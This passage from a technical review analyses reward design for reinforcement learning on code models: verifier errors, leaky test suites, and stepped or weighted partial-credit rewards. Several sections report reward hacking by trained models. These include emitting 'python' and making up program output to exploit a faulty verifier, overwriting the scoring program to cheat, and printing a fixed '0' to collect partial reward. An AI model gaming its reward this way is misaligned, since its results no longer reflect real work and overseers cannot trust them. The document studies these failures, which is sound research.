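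One experiment tested less random errors by replacing the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted the results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best validation reward was 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it was 0.704, and later in training the judge's rewards kept rising while the true pass rate fell. There was only one run per judge, and the smaller judge made more mistakes. Still, this divergence is a typical sign that a model is learning to exploit a faulty verifier.

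### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors under controlled conditions. They call an error systematic if it depends on the problem and the answer, and random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. The tasks were sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the true answer. They added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier and trained two models for 500 steps. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the test questions at the sampling settings used in training.

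| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | OLMo3-7B, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accept half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Reject correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
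| Accept any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the rejected formula marker mostly delayed learning. The models first stopped using the marker and then improved almost as if the verifier had been perfect. But the delay can be long. With random rejections, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when training ended.

Accepting near misses produced a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the models still gave, so nearly all rollouts earned a reward of 1 and nearly every group had zero advantage. The models had learned to get close to the answer, and the reward gave them almost no further push toward getting it exactly right. "Certainly" also led to a plateau, while "python" led to a collapse.

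The theory of random errors does not predict that collapse, because it assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of a reward. Under that assumption, a verifier with false positives and no false negatives has J = 1 − b, which cannot be negative, so the worst outcome would be no learning. Here, wrong answers containing "python" always earned the reward and other wrong answers never did. At the start, an ordinary answer earned about 0.2 on average, because the models solved about a fifth of the problems, while any answer with the trigger earned 1. Training therefore reinforced the trigger, along with whatever the model tended to write around it.

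This was fairly harmless for "Certainly", because the models put the word at the beginning and then worked through the sum as usual. For "python", they wrote a short program and made up its output. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation by using about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers for OLMo, one per run. For each phrase, they measured how often the model used it before training and the average true advantage of the answers containing it. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, which were worse than average. When it was rewarded, the model began repeating its instructions without solving anything, and accuracy fell to 2%. The answers containing "Let me verify" were equally poor, but only 5.9% of answers contained it. The model stopped using the phrase before it could do harm, and accuracy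 reached 89%. "To the result" was common and appeared in good answers, and accuracy levelled off at 68%.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and on what comes with it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same loophole had no effect on it. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the models did not come to rely on it, presumably because correct answers were rewarded more reliably. The initial error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value halves the range of wrong answers that pass, yet it led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, especially for OLMo.

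The collapse recurred with other random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, but the tasks were all arithmetic and the errors were artificial. For code, the clearest cases come from models that can overwrite the program that scores them. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such experiment, by Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of problems. But in a similar set-up by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

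### A test of ordinary leaky suites

In most code training, the model has no access to the scoring program, and no single trick gets past a weak test suite on every problem, because the kinds of mistakes the suite accepts vary from problem to problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effects of these ordinary false positives in an experiment with main comparisons and criteria fixed in advance. The earlier finding that only about half of MBPP's apparent false positives are wrong programs comes from the same paper.

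Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems with two sources of binary reward, using five random seeds and 400 steps for each. One source was the original tests, which average about three per problem, and the other was the extra tests in MBPP+, which average about 105. Zhang then scored the resulting models with extra tests on 292 other problems from MBPP and HumanEval.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward, but the model trained on the extra tests was only 0.20 points better on the new problems. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the 0.20-point gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for calling the leak harmless on average. Two other models, with 1.3 and 1 billion parameters, gave broadly similar results, though the smaller one's intervals were wider.

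An audit that took little compute predicted on which problems the model would be rewarded for incorrect programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On the 77 problems the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

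Zhang's evidence suggests that so many undeserved rewards did so little damage because training mostly rewarded mistakes the model was already making. The share of false positives among rewarded programs rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on most of the problems where the leak persisted. On the problem with the largest such leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another, so the model had not settled on a trick. A mistake that slips past the tests for one MBPP problem also usually earns nothing on the next, unlike the word "python", which earned a reward on every question.

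The rewards could mislead the model. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests. On new problems that the audit flagged as leaky, the model trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse than the other model. But the difference was reversed for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, so it may well be due to chance.

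By Zhang's count, repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the rewarded false positives, but Zhang did not retrain a model on the repaired suites. For some of those problems, the extra tests are at fault and would need repair too. Switching every problem to the extra tests removed the inflated reward, but the 0.20-point gap suggests that a partial repair would do more to correct the reward than to improve the model.

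These results cover small models, short problems and brief training. An 800-step follow-up with the two other models found no growth in false positives, but for the smaller model it had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise. The main model also gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval over all of training, so even a 0.75-point loss from the leak would be large relative to the gain. A larger model trained for longer has more opportunity to learn errors that earn reward on many problems, and Zhang makes no claim about that case.

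### Why tolerance of noise does not extend to bad tests

A false negative mostly removes information. Under binary reward, a bad test that fails every correct program leaves the model nothing to learn from. If the test fails only some correct programs, the model can learn to write the others. When Egashira and colleagues made their verifier reject all answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved as usual. In the earlier quotient problem, where the checker rejects ten decimal places, the model could similarly learn to print fewer. The missing information can still lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Xu and colleagues in which repairing a mathematics checker's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

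A false positive rewards the model for writing a wrong program. Random errors reward different wrong programs, so their effects largely cancel, but a persistent error rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it.

Some bad tests cause both errors, for example when the expected output comes from a reference program with a bug. Such a test rejects correct programs and accepts programs with the same bug, so J is −1 when comparing these two groups. Each time the model trains on the problem, the reward pushes it towards the bug.

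An average error rate doesn't show this. If 10% of problems have such a test, the wrong programs on those problems all share the bug, and the remaining suites are perfect, the average J is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Flipping 10% of all verdicts at random would give the same average. Random flips weaken the training signal on every problem, but it still favors correct programs, and longer training makes up the difference. With the bad tests, the signal is at full strength on 90% of problems but favors wrong programs on the other 10%, however long training lasts. The equation from Rad and colleagues applies to each problem separately, so training still goes in the wrong direction on problems where J is negative, even when the average J is high.

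The closest measurement of this kind of error comes from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, which rewards the model for mistakes it is already inclined to make. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss was therefore modest at realistic error rates.

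Bad unit tests probably make J zero more often than they make it negative. J lies between −0.1 and 0.1 on the more than 4,000 CodeContests problems whose suites reject nearly every submission, right or wrong. If those measurements are right, a model can learn almost nothing from binary reward on about 40% of the problems examined, even though many of its programs for them may be correct.

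## A stepped reward based on the share of tests passed

Partial credit can recover the signal that binary reward loses when a test is bad, but it also rewards wrong programs that happen to pass many tests. A stepped reward limits this by keeping partial credit small and adding a large increase for passing every test. Zhang, Yan and colleagues built a reward of this kind into RobustTests, their system for training code models on contest problems, which they published in August 2026.

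### Tests built from nearly correct programs

Zhang and colleagues use the language model Kimi-K2 to write programs with subtle faults. They run three prompts three times each, one for programs that fail on edge cases, one for hidden logical paths, and one for special inputs. Kimi-K2 then writes tests to expose these faults, along with an input validator.

One problem in the paper came with 177 tests, and 12 faulty programs led to 75 more. The validator removed two tests, and the researchers dropped another two that the faulty programs passed, leaving 248. For training, they cut each suite to about 40 tests. They recorded which faulty programs failed each test, grouped tests with similar records, and took tests from each group in turn, starting with the most typical. This avoids filling the suite with tests that all catch the same mistake.

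That problem also shows how bad tests get through. It gives a tree and, for each vertex, the sum of its distances to all the others. The task is to find the length of every edge, and the statement guarantees that the lengths are whole numbers of at least 1. The validator checks that the graph is a tree and that the numbers are in range, but not that suitable lengths exist. It accepted a test with eight vertices in a line, where the sums for the first two vertices are 32 and 28. The edge between them counts towards seven of the first vertex's distances and only one of the second's, so the two sums must differ by six times its length, which would have to be 4/6. The reference solution printed 0, and correct programs from Qwen3-32B failed the test.

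A test that the paper presents as typical of the method's output has the same flaw, apparently unnoticed. Its six vertices lie in a line with sums of 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15, which would require an edge of length 3/4. Changing each 12 to 11 would make the test valid, with every edge of length 1.

The validators rejected about 30% of the roughly 200 raw tests per problem. When the researchers inspected accepted tests by hand, they found that about 10% were still invalid, an average of four in a suite of 40.

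### The reward formula

If x is the pass rate, the reward is

1.1 if x = 1; −0.1 if x = 0; and 0.1 × x otherwise.

The conditions "= 1" and "= 0" in the printed formula make sense only if they refer to the share of tests passed. If they referred to the number of tests passed, a program that passed only one test would earn the top reward.

With 40 tests, a program earns 0.075 for passing 30, 0.0975 for passing 39 and 1.1 for passing all 40. The last test is therefore worth about 1, while most other tests are worth 0.0025 each.

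This jump usually keeps programs that fail a test below the group average once any program passes the full suite. Zhang and colleagues used groups of eight. If one program earns 1.1 and the other seven each pass at least one test, the mean is at least 1.1/8, or 0.1375. Partial credit never exceeds 0.1, so every program that fails a test has a negative advantage. In such groups, the stepped reward behaves almost like the binary one. For example, if three programs pass everything and the other five have pass rates of 0.9, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.1, GRPO gives the full passes an advantage of +1.29, the same as under binary reward, and the failures between −0.71 and −0.87 instead of −0.77 each.

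The reward also has a smaller step at the bottom. Passing one test out of 40 instead of none raises it from −0.1 to 0.0025, which is a larger increase than going from one test to 39. The penalty for passing none presumably discourages programs that crash or print nothing useful, but it can also favor trivial programs, such as one that always prints "NO" when "NO" is the right answer to one of the tests. In a group where one program passes 30 tests, another passes one and the other six pass none, the program that passes one gets a GRPO advantage of +1.08. With the plain pass rate as the reward, it would get −0.29.

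### When a correct program ranks above a wrong one

Suppose that a suite has m tests, of which B are bad, and that every correct program fails all the bad ones. A correct program then passes m − B tests. A wrong program that fails v valid tests and passes g bad ones passes m − B − v + g. The correct program therefore earns more partial credit only if

v > g.

Partial credit ranks a correct program above a wrong one only if the wrong program fails more valid tests than the number of bad tests it passes. Suppose a suite has 40 tests, four of them bad, so that a correct program passes 36. A wrong program that fails six valid tests and passes one bad test passes 31 in total and ranks below the correct program. But a wrong program that fails one valid test and passes two bad ones passes 37 and ranks above it. Binary reward gives all three programs zero, while partial credit distinguishes between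 them but can rank a wrong program above a correct one.

The condition is easier to apply as an average. Let q be the share of bad tests, d the probability that the wrong program fails a valid test, and t the probability that it passes a bad one. The correct program has the higher expected pass rate if

d / t > q / (1 − q).

If 10% of tests are bad and the wrong program passes half of those, it must fail more than 5.6% of the valid tests to rank below a correct program on average. The subtle bug in the earlier example, which failed 5% of tests, falls just short of that threshold. If only 1% of tests are bad, the threshold drops to about 0.5%. Adding tests of the same quality leaves the expected order unchanged and makes chance reversals rarer, whereas under binary reward each added test lowers a correct program's chance of earning anything.

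How often wrong programs pass bad tests depends on what is wrong with the tests. In the tree problem, the expected output reflects how one program handled an impossible input. A wrong program passes only if it handles that input the same way, so t is probably low.

A bug in the reference solution is much worse. A program that copies the bug passes every test, and v is zero because any test that triggers the bug is bad. The program earns 1.1, while a correct program earns less than 0.1. Partial credit does not fix this problem, and the reward favours the wrong program by more than 1 point.

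A wrong program that passes every test earns 1.1, just as a correct one does, because the stepped reward only distinguishes between programs that fail at least one test. Lowering the reward for these false positives requires a better test.

Partial credit also gives positive advantages to a larger number of wrong programs. If all eight programs in a group are wrong and none passes the suite, the stepped reward still makes those that pass the most tests more likely, unless all eight earn the same reward.

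### One bad test in a group of eight

Suppose a suite has 40 tests, one of which is bad. A group contains three correct programs that each pass 39 tests and five wrong ones that each pass 30. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from binary reward and a sound suite.

| Reward and suite | GRPO (correct / wrong) | Dr. GRPO (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, sound suite | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.63 / −0.38 |
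| Binary, one bad test | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Stepped, one bad test | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.014 / −0.008 |

Under binary reward, the bad test removes the entire signal, but the stepped reward still gives the correct programs 0.0975 each and the wrong ones 0.075 each. The mean is 0.0834 and the standard deviation is 0.0109, which gives the same GRPO advantages as binary reward with a sound suite. When a group contains only two different rewards, the gap between them appears in both the numerator and the denominator of GRPO's formula and cancels, so the advantages depend only on how many programs receive each reward.

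Dr. GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the reward gap affects the strength of the signal. With a gap of 0.0225 instead of 1, the signal is about 44 times weaker than the clean one. It still points in the right direction, but groups with a full pass would outweigh it. The repair therefore depends on the same division that the Dr. GRPO paper criticised for inflating advantages.

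Dividing by the standard deviation may explain why the exact amount of partial credit made little difference in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues varied the scale, which is 0.1 in the standard formula, and found performance stable from 0.05 to 0.20 but lower at zero. If no program in a group passes the full suite, every reward is proportional to the scale, assuming the penalty for passing nothing changes with it. The division then cancels the scale, so 0.05 and 0.20 produce the same advantages, while zero produces none. Without the division, the update from such a group would be four times as strong at 0.20 as at 0.05. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic that the paper does not test, and it assumes the training divided by the standard deviation. The results would also look flat if partial credit had little effect at any scale.

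The division amplifies unhelpful differences just as much. Suppose instead that the fortieth test is sound and is the only one with a large worst-case input. Three programs that are too slow for it pass 39 tests, and five programs with other bugs pass 30. The slow programs also get +1.29, although they are wrong. This group's results don't distinguish slow programs that fail a sound test from correct programs that fail a bad one.

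The jump in reward for passing every test can separate the two cases later. If the model eventually writes a program fast enough to pass all 40 tests, a group might contain that program, three slow ones and four that pass 30 tests. The fast program then gets an advantage of +2.64, and the advantage of the slow ones falls from +1.29 to −0.34. If the test is bad, no correct program ever passes it, and correct programs keep their positive advantage over programs that pass 30. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a curriculum that leads the model from partial success to full correctness. The curriculum depends on programs that pass more tests being closer to a correct one, but other researchers have found that they often aren't.

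### What the training runs found

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the roughly 3,300 problems left after filtering by difficulty. They tested it on problems from August 2024 to January 2025 in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. To isolate the effect of the reward, they trained with the binary and the stepped reward on three sets of tests.

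| Tests used in training | Binary reward | Stepped reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 | 0.89 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 | 0.55 |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 | 1.19 |

The stepped reward did better than the binary reward in all three comparisons. The gain was largest without the validator, when the suites contained the most invalid tests, as one would expect if partial credit compensates for false negatives. But the validator helped more than the stepped reward did. Under binary reward, it raised the score by 1.82 points, from 66.02 to 67.84. Without the validator, the stepped reward made up about two thirds of that difference.

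Most of the paper's main gain of about 3 points comes from the tests. In the main comparison, the researchers used binary reward with the other test suites and the stepped reward with their own, RobustTests, so both the tests and the reward changed. The ablation separates the two effects. Moving from CodeContests+ with binary reward to RobustTests with the stepped reward adds 2.98 points. Changing the tests first adds 2.43 points, and then changing the reward adds 0.55. In the opposite order, the reward adds 0.89 and the tests add 2.09. The tests contribute at least 70% of the gain in either order.

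Other teams have also improved results by changing only the tests. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same problems, once with the original CodeContests tests and once with their *CodeContests+* tests. On nearly the same LiveCodeBench period, the newer tests raised the score by 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium and 1.1 on hard. For *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised their tests after running them on programs known to be correct or incorrect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on their suites scored 34.57%, against 29.61% with the largest *CodeContests+* suites.

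Training on CodeContests+ with binary reward may have barely improved Qwen3-32B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the released model a LiveCodeBench score of 65.7, about the same as its 65.41 after that training. The comparison is rough because the released model's score covers October 2024 to February 2025. If the comparison holds, the whole system improved the released model by nearly 3 points, of which the stepped reward contributed less than one.

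The Codeforces results are harder to interpret because the paper labels them inconsistently. The main comparison lists figures of about 84 to 86 under "Rating", but the reward ablation lists figures in that range under "Score" and figures between 35 and 39 under "Rating". Neither range looks like an ordinary Codeforces rating; the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 1,977 for the released model. With the stepped reward, the "Score" figures rise by 0.28, 0.83 and 1.20 points, in the order of the table's rows. The "Rating" figures rise by more than 2 on CodeContests+ and on the suites without the validator, but only from 38.47 to 38.50 on the full RobustTests suites.

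### Whether the differences exceed the noise

Zhang and colleagues report one score per setting, with no error bars or repeated training runs. They follow the evaluation procedure in *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the Ling Team's report on Ring-1T, which averages LiveCodeBench scores over four answers per problem. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) dates version 5 of the benchmark to the same six months, and *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025) reports that it contains 279 problems. One point is therefore about three problems, and the stepped reward's gains amount to between 1.5 and 3.3 problems.

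Some of the variation comes from randomness in the model's answers. For that reason, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* averages over eight answers per problem on this benchmark, and notes that the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this variation by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode problems, with two prompts. For the median model, about 74% of the variance in individual results came from differences between problems, and the other 26% from random differences between answers to the same problem.

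Their split gives a rough estimate of the noise in the RobustTests scores. When two models answer the same problems, only the random part matters for comparing them on those problems. At a score of 66%, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.224, and 26% of that is about 0.057. With 279 problems and four answers each, the standard deviation of a score is

√(0.057 / (279 × 4)) ≈ 0.007,

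or 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 points in either direction.

The stepped reward's three gains are all too small to distinguish from this noise, as is the validator's 1.82-point gain. The three gains average 0.88 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to 2.0, which suggests a small benefit but doesn't establish one. The whole system's 2.98-point gain does exceed the noise from sampling answers.

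This estimate is probably too optimistic. Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which gives less varied answers than the 0.6 Qwen recommends for this model. The estimate also leaves out differences between training runs, which only repeated training could measure. It is even less certain whether the gains would carry over to new problems. When Zhou and colleagues accounted for the choice of problems, they could not tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

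### Why the gain may have been small

Cai and colleagues ran about 11 million contest programs with known verdicts through several sets of tests, and their results are further evidence that bad tests cluster in certain problems. *CodeContests+* suites with an average of 25 tests accepted 85.7% of correct programs, and suites with an average of 97 tests accepted 83.8%. If errors were independent across tests, the larger suites would have accepted only about 55%.

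Partial credit could be especially useful on these problems. If 30 of a problem's 40 tests are bad, a correct program still passes the ten sound tests and earns 0.025. A wrong program earns less if it fails some of the sound tests and passes none of the bad ones. GRPO would turn even this small difference into a full-strength update. But if all 40 tests are bad, the correct program earns −0.1 and the reward cannot help.

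But the training set contained few such problems, because Zhang and colleagues kept only those that Qwen3-32B solved between 20% and 90% of the time. On a problem with a 20% success rate, only 17% of groups of eight programs have no full pass, and at a 50% success rate only 0.4% do. In most of the remaining groups, binary reward distinguishes the programs that pass from those that fail. Near the top of the range, many groups consist entirely of full passes, and the stepped reward gives all of them the same 1.1. Some bad tests did remain. The researchers mention problems where faulty new tests kept rejecting correct programs.

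The results for HardTests also suggest that false negatives did limited damage on the filtered problems. Zhang and colleagues obtained similar LiveCodeBench scores from training on HardTests and on CodeContests+, whose suites accepted about 85% of correct programs. Cai and colleagues found that the HardTests suites accepted only 68.1%, although He and colleagues had measured a recall of over 90% on human programs. If the lower figure is right and false negatives did serious damage, binary reward should have produced much lower scores on HardTests than on CodeContests+.

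A stronger test of the stepped reward would use the problems that the filter removed for low success rates. Some of these problems may have correct solutions that the tests reject, and partial credit could recover a signal that binary reward loses. Others are too hard for the model, so every program in a group is wrong, and the stepped reward would train the model on differences in how many tests the wrong programs pass.

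## Other ways to grade partial success

The stepped reward counts every test equally and keeps partial credit small. Other designs give credit for reaching a stage such as running without a crash, weight harder tests more heavily, or change the reward rule during training. A bad test affects each design differently.

### Fixed scores for compiling, running and passing

Partial credit for code is older than GRPO. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, gave every program one of four scores:

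- −1.0 if it does not compile
- −0.6 if it compiles but crashes on the tests
- −0.3 if it runs but fails any test
- +1.0 if it passes all of them

Their 770-million-parameter model solved only about 2% of problems on the first attempt, so rewarding only full passes would rarely have given it anything to learn from. They had the model write a baseline program by always choosing the most probable next token, then subtracted the baseline's score from each sampled program's score. A sampled program could therefore earn a positive signal by beating the baseline, even if both were wrong.

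This ladder gives the same −0.3 to a program that fails one test and to a program that fails all of them. If one test is bad, a correct program may score no higher than one that prints nonsense, and it scores even lower, −0.6, if an invalid test input makes it crash.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, kept these scores and added another that grows with the pass rate x:

−0.3 + 1.3x.

For a program that runs without errors, the two scores sum to −0.6 + 1.3x if it fails any test and to 2.0 if it passes them all. This is already a stepped reward, with a jump of 1.3 at a full pass. But partial credit covers half the range here, whereas in RobustTests it never exceeds 0.1 out of 1.1.

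With one bad test among 40, a correct program scores 0.67 and a wrong one that passes 30 tests scores 0.38, so the correct program ranks higher. But RLTF weakens this signal by using the best program the model has written so far for that problem as a baseline. Once a correct program has passed 39 tests, later correct programs only match the baseline and get no signal, although worse programs still get a negative one.

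The pass-rate score produced only a tiny measured benefit. On the 5,000 test problems of APPS, a collection of programming exercises, it raised pass@1 from 1.41% to 1.45%, a gain of about two problems, and pass@1000 from 19.32% to 19.92%.

Giving a fixed reward to any program that runs can also backfire. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to write Lua, with a reward of 1 for a full pass and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong output. The partial reward rose faster than the full one. Many of the programs ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

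A short calculation explains the attraction. Suppose that an honest attempt passes every test with probability p and ends in an error with probability c. It earns p + 0.2(1 − p − c) on average, while a program that prints "0" earns a safe 0.2. Honest attempts pay more only if

c < 4p.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time scores higher on average by printing "0" if more than 20% of its honest attempts end in errors. The threshold is almost the same under CodeRL's scores, where honest attempts do better only if c < 4.3p, with p the share that solve the problem and c the share that end in errors. If a bad test fails every correct program, p is effectively zero, and any risk of an error makes printing "0" the better choice.

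### Levels of difficulty

In *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's LLM-Core team borrowed a scoring rule from the International Olympiad in Informatics, which divides each problem into subtasks with their own points so that contestants can earn credit for incomplete solutions. Ordinary training problems have no subtasks, so the team had several models attempt each problem many times, measured how often their programs passed each test, and grouped tests with similar pass rates into levels.

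The team tried two ways of awarding the points. Under the strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier levels. The soft scheme divides a level's points equally among its tests, and a program earns the points for each test it passes.

*MiMo* compares both schemes with a baseline that uses neither, but only in a graph, without stating the size of any difference. The model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 52.3% to 57.8% over the full course of reinforcement learning. That gain also reflects changes to the algorithm and the choice of problems, so it can't be credited to the reward alone.

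Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, take the cumulative idea further by making every test a level of its own. They run the tests in a fixed order and count how many a program passes before its first failure. With k such tests in a suite of m, the reward is

(k/m)².

Squaring the fraction of tests passed makes late tests worth more than early ones. In a suite of 40 tests, the first adds 0.0006 to the reward and the last adds 0.049. Fu and colleagues intend this to discourage programs that handle only the early tests.

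The experiments trained a newer version of Qwen3-4B on about 4,500 problems from HardTests and on prompts that gave the model one of its own earlier programs to improve. The starting model scored 62.65% on 167 LiveCodeBench problems. Training raised this to 64.22% with all-or-nothing reward, 68.23% with a linear reward and 70.40% with the squared reward. The ranking was the same on a later set of problems.

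The gap of about six points between the squared and all-or-nothing rewards is far larger than any gain from the stepped reward. One likely reason is that full passes were rarer. Many of the prompts asked the model to repair a program it had already got wrong, and Fu and colleagues note that successful repairs are rare when the prompt contains no information about the failure. The HardTests suites may also have rejected many correct programs, if Cai and colleagues' low estimate of the suites' acceptance rate is right.

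### Correcting for too many easy tests

Many trainers still weight all tests equally. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for example, satisfying 3 of 12 requested checks earns partial credit of 0.25. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang and colleagues argue that equal weights teach the model too much about easy tests, and propose a method, VeRPO, to correct this.

They begin with a general formula for partial credit:

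reward = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ,

where pⱼ is 1 if the program passes test j and 0 if it fails, and wⱼ is the weight of that test. Setting every weight to 1/m gives the pass rate.

Now let ρⱼ be the share of the group's programs that pass test j. The group's average reward is

w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + wₘρₘ.

A program must score above this average to get a positive advantage. Easy tests contribute most of the average because there are many of them and each has a high ρ. Before training, on 53% of TACO problems and 58% of CodeContests problems, Qwen3-8B had a pass rate above 0.8 on more than 90% of the tests. The imbalance grows during training as the model learns to pass tests of medium difficulty.

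A test that every program passes is harmless here, since it raises each reward and the average by the same amount. Tests that nearly every program passes are a problem, because a program that fails many of them loses more than it can gain by passing a few hard ones.

Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of programs, and ten hard ones, each passed by 20%. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. A has the higher pass rate, 0.82 to B's 0.50.

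One remedy is to give hard tests more weight. VeRPO weights each test by exp(−aρ), where ρ is its pass rate and a = 2, so each easy test counts for 0.150 and each hard one for 0.670. A still scores higher, 13.5 to 10.85. Under this formula, the hardest test can have at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of the easiest, so easy tests can outweigh hard ones when there are ten times as many.

VeRPO therefore also divides each weight by the local density, which is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate:

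wⱼ = exp(−2ρⱼ) / N(ρⱼ), with N(ρⱼ) = Σᵢ exp(−(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)² / 2σ²).

Each test with the same pass rate as test j adds 1 to N, and tests with very different pass rates add almost nothing. The width σ determines what counts as similar. In the example, the 100 easy tests together now have the weight of a single test, and so do the ten hard tests together. B scores higher, 0.41 to 0.135. Whether B is closer to a solution is debatable, since it fails half of the easy tests.

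VeRPO's last component is a separate reward for passing every test. This reward is 0.95 on the first attempt and 5% less on each later one when the model gets several attempts. VeRPO subtracts the group average from each of the two rewards and adds the results, without dividing by the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tested the components on Codeforces problems, allowing up to four attempts at each. The model trained with ordinary GRPO and a binary reward solved 31.61% of them. The table gives the results for the other combinations.

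| Partial credit | Without the full-pass term | With the full-pass term |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.68% |
| Raw pass rate | 29.41% | 35.75% |
| Weighted by difficulty | 35.23% | 35.11% |
| Weighted by difficulty and density | 37.62% | 40.44% |

The raw pass rate did worse than binary reward when used alone. Dividing by density added 2.4 points without the full-pass term and 5.3 with it, so correcting for numerous easy tests evidently matters. Partial credit doesn't explain all of the complete method's 8.83-point gain over binary reward. The full-pass term alone scored 3.07 points more than ordinary GRPO, although both reward only full passes. The discount for later attempts or the lack of division by the standard deviation may account for this difference.

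The gains were smaller in other settings. When the model had only one attempt per problem, VeRPO beat binary reward by an average of 1.26 points across six benchmarks. The paper reports a single score per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) independently compared reward schemes by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to fix bugs in Python repositories. Easy tests dominate even more here, because most of a repository's tests already pass before the model changes anything. Under the raw pass rate, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages, and performance soon collapsed. Test weights fixed before training, as in *MiMo*, also led to a clear drop. Li and colleagues had likewise found no consistent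 gain from fixed weights on contest problems.

An adapted version of VeRPO remained stable but did not clearly outperform binary reward. It solved 34.45% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.63% for binary reward, and 19.50% of the Python tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro, compared with 16.54% for binary reward.

Xu and colleagues propose grouping tests by behaviour instead of by pass rate. Tests that fail exactly the same patches in a rollout group count as one test, and identical patches count as one patch. Each test group's weight is proportional to the share of distinct patches that fail it, so tests that every patch passes get zero weight. A model trained with this rule scored 35.83% on Verified and 19.88% on Pro. Also scoring the code at intermediate points of a rollout raised the results to 38.30% and 20.16%. They used the same random seed for all training runs, so the comparison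 does not measure how much results vary from run to run.

### When a bad test looks like a hard one

All of these weighting schemes are based on estimates of a test's difficulty from programs' failures. But programs also fail bad tests, so a bad test tends to get a high weight.

Cleaning the data removes only some of these tests. *MiMo* dropped problems whose reference solution failed any test, but this can't catch a wrong expected output that came from the reference solution itself. It dropped problems without a reference solution only when strong models passed none of the tests in 16 attempts, so a suite with 39 sound tests and one bad one would normally stay in.

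Suppose a suite has 40 tests, of which 36 are easy enough that every program passes them, three are hard but sound, and one is bad. A group of eight programs contains three correct ones, which fail only the bad test, and five wrong ones, which fail the three hard tests. One of the wrong programs passes the bad test because it happens to give the output required by that test. The table shows the reward for each kind of program. The rewards for *MiMo* are based on the assumption that the 36 easy tests form one level and the remaining four form another, with each level worth half a point.

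| Reward | Correct (39 passed) | Wrong (36 passed) | Wrong, but matches the bad test (37 passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
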